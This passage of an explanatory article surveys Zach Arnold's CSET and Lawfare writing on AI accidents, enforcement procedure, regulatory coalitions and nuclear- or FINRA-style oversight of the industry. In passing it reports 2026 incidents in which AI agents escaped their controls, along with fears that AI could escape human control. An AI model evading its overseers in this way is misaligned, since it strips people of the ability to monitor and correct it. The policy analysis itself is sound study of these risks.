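ETO had announced the end of PARAT and ORCA on 25 March 2026, and CSET listed Melot as a former employee by October. There is no evidence that either event was connected with Arnold's departure. In December 2026 ETO still offered eight tools, including AGORA and the three it launched with, and on 3 December it published an analysis of where American AI talent is concentrated.

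## What has he argued about AI risk and regulation?

Between 2021 and 2025, Arnold wrote four pieces on AI risk and regulation, each with a current or former CSET colleague. He wrote first about how AI systems fail, then about who should make companies prevent those failures.

### AI accidents

In the CSET policy brief *AI Accidents* (2021), Arnold and Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, argued that AI accidents were as urgent a problem as deliberate misuse. Much of the worry about AI at the time concerned misuse, such as drone attacks or discrimination by authoritarian governments. But companies, governments and armed forces were also preparing to put fragile software into power plants, hospitals and weapons, where a malfunction can kill people.

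They sorted failures into three kinds, using a framework from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a robustness failure, a system malfunctions because its inputs are abnormal or unlike the data it learned from. In a specification failure, it pursues a goal subtly different from what its designers intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control it while it is running.

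One of their fictional examples shows how a company can fix one kind of failure and then suffer another, in this case a failure of robustness. Enercorp, a large utility, uses a program called OptiVolt to decide which power plants to run. OptiVolt forecasts profits minute by minute from live data, starting plants when the forecast shows a profit and shutting them down when it shows a loss. One day an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, showing a huge oversupply of electricity. The error lasts a few seconds, but by then OptiVolt has shut down several major plants and blacked out the region.

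Enercorp then adds a filter for obviously false data. The following year a heat wave raises prices sharply, and the new version of OptiVolt switches production rapidly between plants to exploit local price differences. Its instructions don't account for wear on the equipment, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and the grid goes down again. This is a specification failure, because the data were accurate and OptiVolt was maximising profit as Enercorp had instructed.

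Another scenario illustrates a failure of assurance. Software that directs ambulances in New York suddenly starts sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's strange decisions have always worked out before.

Arnold and Toner expected severe accidents to be more likely where systems are complex, act too fast for people to intervene, or have untrained or distracted users. A flaw also does more damage when many products share the same model. Competition increases the danger by tempting companies to skimp on testing. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning. Boeing rushed its development to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people.

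They made four recommendations:

- The government should collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation. It could encourage companies to report by protecting their commercial secrets, or make some reports compulsory.
- It should spend more on safety research, which they said received almost none of the billions going into AI. ETO's later counts of safety articles also found a small share.
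- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should build a public "testbed" with standard data and tests for checking AI systems.
- The United States should work on safety with its allies, and perhaps with China, which faces the same risk of accidents.

The scenarios are invented, though most draw on real incidents, and they cannot show how often such accidents will happen. Some also blur the line between accident and misuse. In one, insurgents paint patterns on school buses to trick an American targeting system into marking the buses as enemy vehicles.

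A more serious weakness is that the brief's recommendations mostly produce knowledge, although Arnold and Toner blame some accidents on competition. A company may know its product is risky and still release it because a rival is about to release one. Compulsory reporting would put more pressure on companies, but they listed it as only one option. By 2026 some specialists thought the gentler options had failed. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls, a director at the Institute for Law & AI called voluntary company reports "insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate.

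### Procedure

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought many calls for new AI laws. Arnold then wrote an essay for Lawfare with Micah Musser, a law student and former CSET analyst. *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* (Arnold and Musser, 2023) argued that lawmakers should pay as much attention to how people enforce a law as to what it forbids.

They began by disputing the common belief that AI was largely unregulated. American law already forbids discrimination in hiring, for example, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission presumes discrimination if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a hiring tool accepts 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, so the employer would have to defend its use of the tool. Medical regulators had likewise used their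 existing powers to set conditions for software that detects lesions during endoscopy.

Regulators had nevertheless taken little action over AI. Arnold and Musser thought caution was part of the reason. In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began to treat very poor data security as an unfair or deceptive business practice, relying on wording from 1938. No court explicitly confirmed this power until *FTC v. Wyndham* in 2015. The court accepted the FTC's earlier cases and informal statements as fair warning to companies. Arnold and Musser suspected that the FTC was now issuing guidance on AI to build a similar record before it sued anyone.

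They put more weight on procedure, and used the history of older technologies to show why. Until the mid-nineteenth century, courts did not let anyone with an interest in a case testify, so a passenger hurt in a stagecoach crash could sue the driver but could not describe the crash in court. Injured factory workers also had rights that few could afford to use, until states replaced lawsuits with simpler claims to an administrative body. In the 1970s Congress let private citizens sue polluters, so enforcement no longer depended entirely on government agencies. A 1991 law also let people sue over robocalls and junk faxes.

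Arnold and Musser drew several questions for lawmakers from this history. They asked who may enforce a rule, whether enforcers can act before any harm occurs, and whether victims can bring a claim together. They also asked who has to prove what, how a claimant can obtain evidence such as training data, and who hears the dispute. The law may be on the side of someone who loses welfare benefits because of a faulty model, but it is of little use if each claimant has to hire a lawyer and work out alone what went wrong inside the software. Arnold and Musser suggested that a streamlined claims system might help, but they did not propose a single answer for every use of AI.

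This is traditional legal reasoning from statutes, a court ruling and the history of liability. But the history does not isolate the effect of procedure, because when states reformed workplace claims, they also changed the substance of the law by no longer requiring workers to prove that the employer was at fault. Arnold and Musser mentioned this and claimed only that procedure could matter more than new rules "in some cases".

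Their approach is least suited to catastrophes. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also for Lawfare, Harvard law student Mark Thomas (2026) pointed out that the damage may be irreversible by the time a court has worked out what happened. He added that companies will discount the risk of a disaster too large for them to pay for, a point Arnold had made about coastal refineries in 2017. Letting enforcers act before harm occurs would help, but they would still need a rule to enforce, and laws on discrimination or deceptive advertising do not establish when a model is too dangerous to release. Arnold and Musser accepted that existing laws would not be enough on their own.

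### Doomers and ethicists

By the summer of 2024, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, most of which had stalled. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) partly blamed a feud between supporters of regulation. Toner had sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until late 2023.

The people they called "doomers" fear that future AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. The "ethicists" focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and poor conditions for the workers who prepare AI's training data. Many ethicists dismiss talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by technology companies to distract from the harm they already do, and many doomers consider present harms trivial compared with the disasters they fear. Ethicists also tend to share the concerns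 of the left, while more doomers are libertarians or national security hawks.

Arnold and Toner argued that this quarrel helped companies and investors who opposed both groups. A manifesto popular in Silicon Valley listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together as enemies. In a podcast the next month, *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda for AI Doomers and AI Ethicists* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024), Toner explained that lawmakers find it hard to settle on a solution when they call five experts and get five different answers.

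Toner also conceded that the division into two camps was a simplification and that their feud was only one cause of the deadlock. An example from Arnold suggests that industry opposition mattered more than the feud. He said that SB 1047, a California bill supported mainly by one camp, had almost single-handedly created a large, well-organised opposition. Companies fought the bill because it might pass, and they would have had the same reason to fight a bill from a united movement.

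The essay proposed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons. Government agencies needed more money, more staff who understood AI, and better tests. Developers relied heavily on "red teaming", in which people try to make a system misbehave, but this rarely produced results that others could reproduce or compare. Companies building high-stakes systems should disclose information such as their training data and internal test results. The government should run a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate them. The law should make clear when developers have to pay for the harm their systems cause.

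Independent auditing was the most developed proposal. Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies could require outside certification for some of the AI they buy. They also wanted a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies. Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, raised the danger of "auditwashing", in which a weak audit makes a company look responsible. Toner replied that the board would set standards and decide which auditors were good enough. Arnold also wanted audit results made public. Neither measure fully removes the auditor's conflict of interest if the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

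SB 1047 also led Arnold to call for flexible rules that would generate the information needed for stronger ones later. Developers complained that the bill threatened them with large penalties unless they assessed the safety of their models in advance, which nobody yet knew how to do well. Arnold thought some of them were being cynical, but he sympathised with the objection. He argued that people who opposed the bill for this reason should support public spending on better tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

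The shared agenda postpones some of the disagreement. An auditor has to know what to test for, and checking whether a model could help to build a weapon takes time away from checking it for racial bias. The two camps could agree to create an auditing body and then argue over its instructions. Arnold did not take a side. He did not say in the essay or on the podcast how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was, or when one might happen.

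A broader coalition did appear two years later. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the Senate a joint letter asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed it, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which both campaign against extreme risks. This fits Arnold and Toner's prediction that such an alliance was possible, but the letter was mainly about catastrophic risk and cited a wave of AI incidents that summer. Those incidents may have done more than any shared agenda to bring the groups together.

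Parts of the agenda have advanced too. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their safety plans. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a critical opinion article in the Washington Examiner, said companies were still "grading their own homework", a phrase Arnold and Toner had used in 2024. In Congress, a bill requiring transparency, incident reporting and outside audits was among 11 AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The White House had already given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

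### The nuclear model

In July 2025, Arnold and his CSET colleague Adrian Thinnyun proposed in The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine, that the AI industry regulate itself. According to CSET's *Why Donald Trump’s AI Strategy Needs More Safeguards* (2025), they wanted a system centred on learning from mistakes, like the one the American nuclear industry built after the Three Mile Island accident. They argued that it would help AI spread safely and prevent a public backlash. Their article appeared the day after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the thinking behind that plan as hands-off.

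A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, after a valve stuck open and operators mistakenly cut back the cooling water. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on. Nuclear utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants, as Camacho (2026) recounts in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

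INPO inspects plants and circulates information about problems so that operators can watch for faults found elsewhere. It is a private body and cannot close a plant, so it relies largely on pressure from within the industry. It grades each plant, and the chief executives learn how their rivals' plants compare with their own. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

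An AI version of INPO would have fewer companies to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that five to ten companies matter most, whereas dozens of utilities ran or were building reactors in 1979. The paper treats this concentration as a reason to borrow from nuclear regulation. But INPO's members operate the plants, while the companies that operate AI systems include many hospitals, banks and utilities. In the 2021 brief's blackout scenario, the accident happens at a utility using the software. A group of leading developers could share lessons about their models and still miss many failures of this kind.

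The nuclear companies also had a strong common interest in safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. CNAS (2025) made the same argument about AI, warning that a single large disaster could undermine trust in the whole industry. The 2026 letter to the Senate offers some support for this, since it responded to particular incidents by demanding rules for every leading developer. However, most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers because of their neighbours' safety practices. AI companies compete directly, and Thomas noted that Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee because its competitors were "blazing ahead".

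The biggest difference is that INPO had a government regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed reactors in 1979 and could shut them down, and the accident led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. A utility that ignored INPO still had to answer to the commission. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes a similar arrangement in aviation, where private bodies share safety information and a federal agency supplies the "teeth". AI companies had no comparable federal regulator in July 2025. However, the commission had failed to prevent Three Mile Island on its own, which supports part of Arnold and Thinnyun's argument.

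Another limit of voluntary membership is that companies can decline to join. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. Their absence matters less while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can still regulate them, but the AI Now Institute argues in *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* that executive orders since 2025 have weakened the commission.

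Thomas's plan would deal with both problems by copying finance instead. Every American brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. Thomas wanted Congress to make leading AI developers join a similar body, so that no company could gain an advantage by staying out. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further safety tests before releasing it. The industry body could fine a company that refused or suspend its model, and the government could overrule the body's decisions. The law would also protect members from antitrust claims when they agreed on safety standards.

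The drawback is that companies would help write the rules they have to obey. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas proposed independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers, and argued that a small membership would be easier to supervise. The groups behind the 2026 letter wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" and asked the government to set standards instead.

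Supervised self-regulation had nevertheless gained powerful supporters by then. In June 2026, Google's president of global affairs used *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* to back an industry body with federal oversight but voluntary audits (Walker, 2026). By August, the White House was reportedly reviewing a proposed regulator modelled on FINRA. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed the proposal on a Lawfare podcast.

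Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI in early December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.
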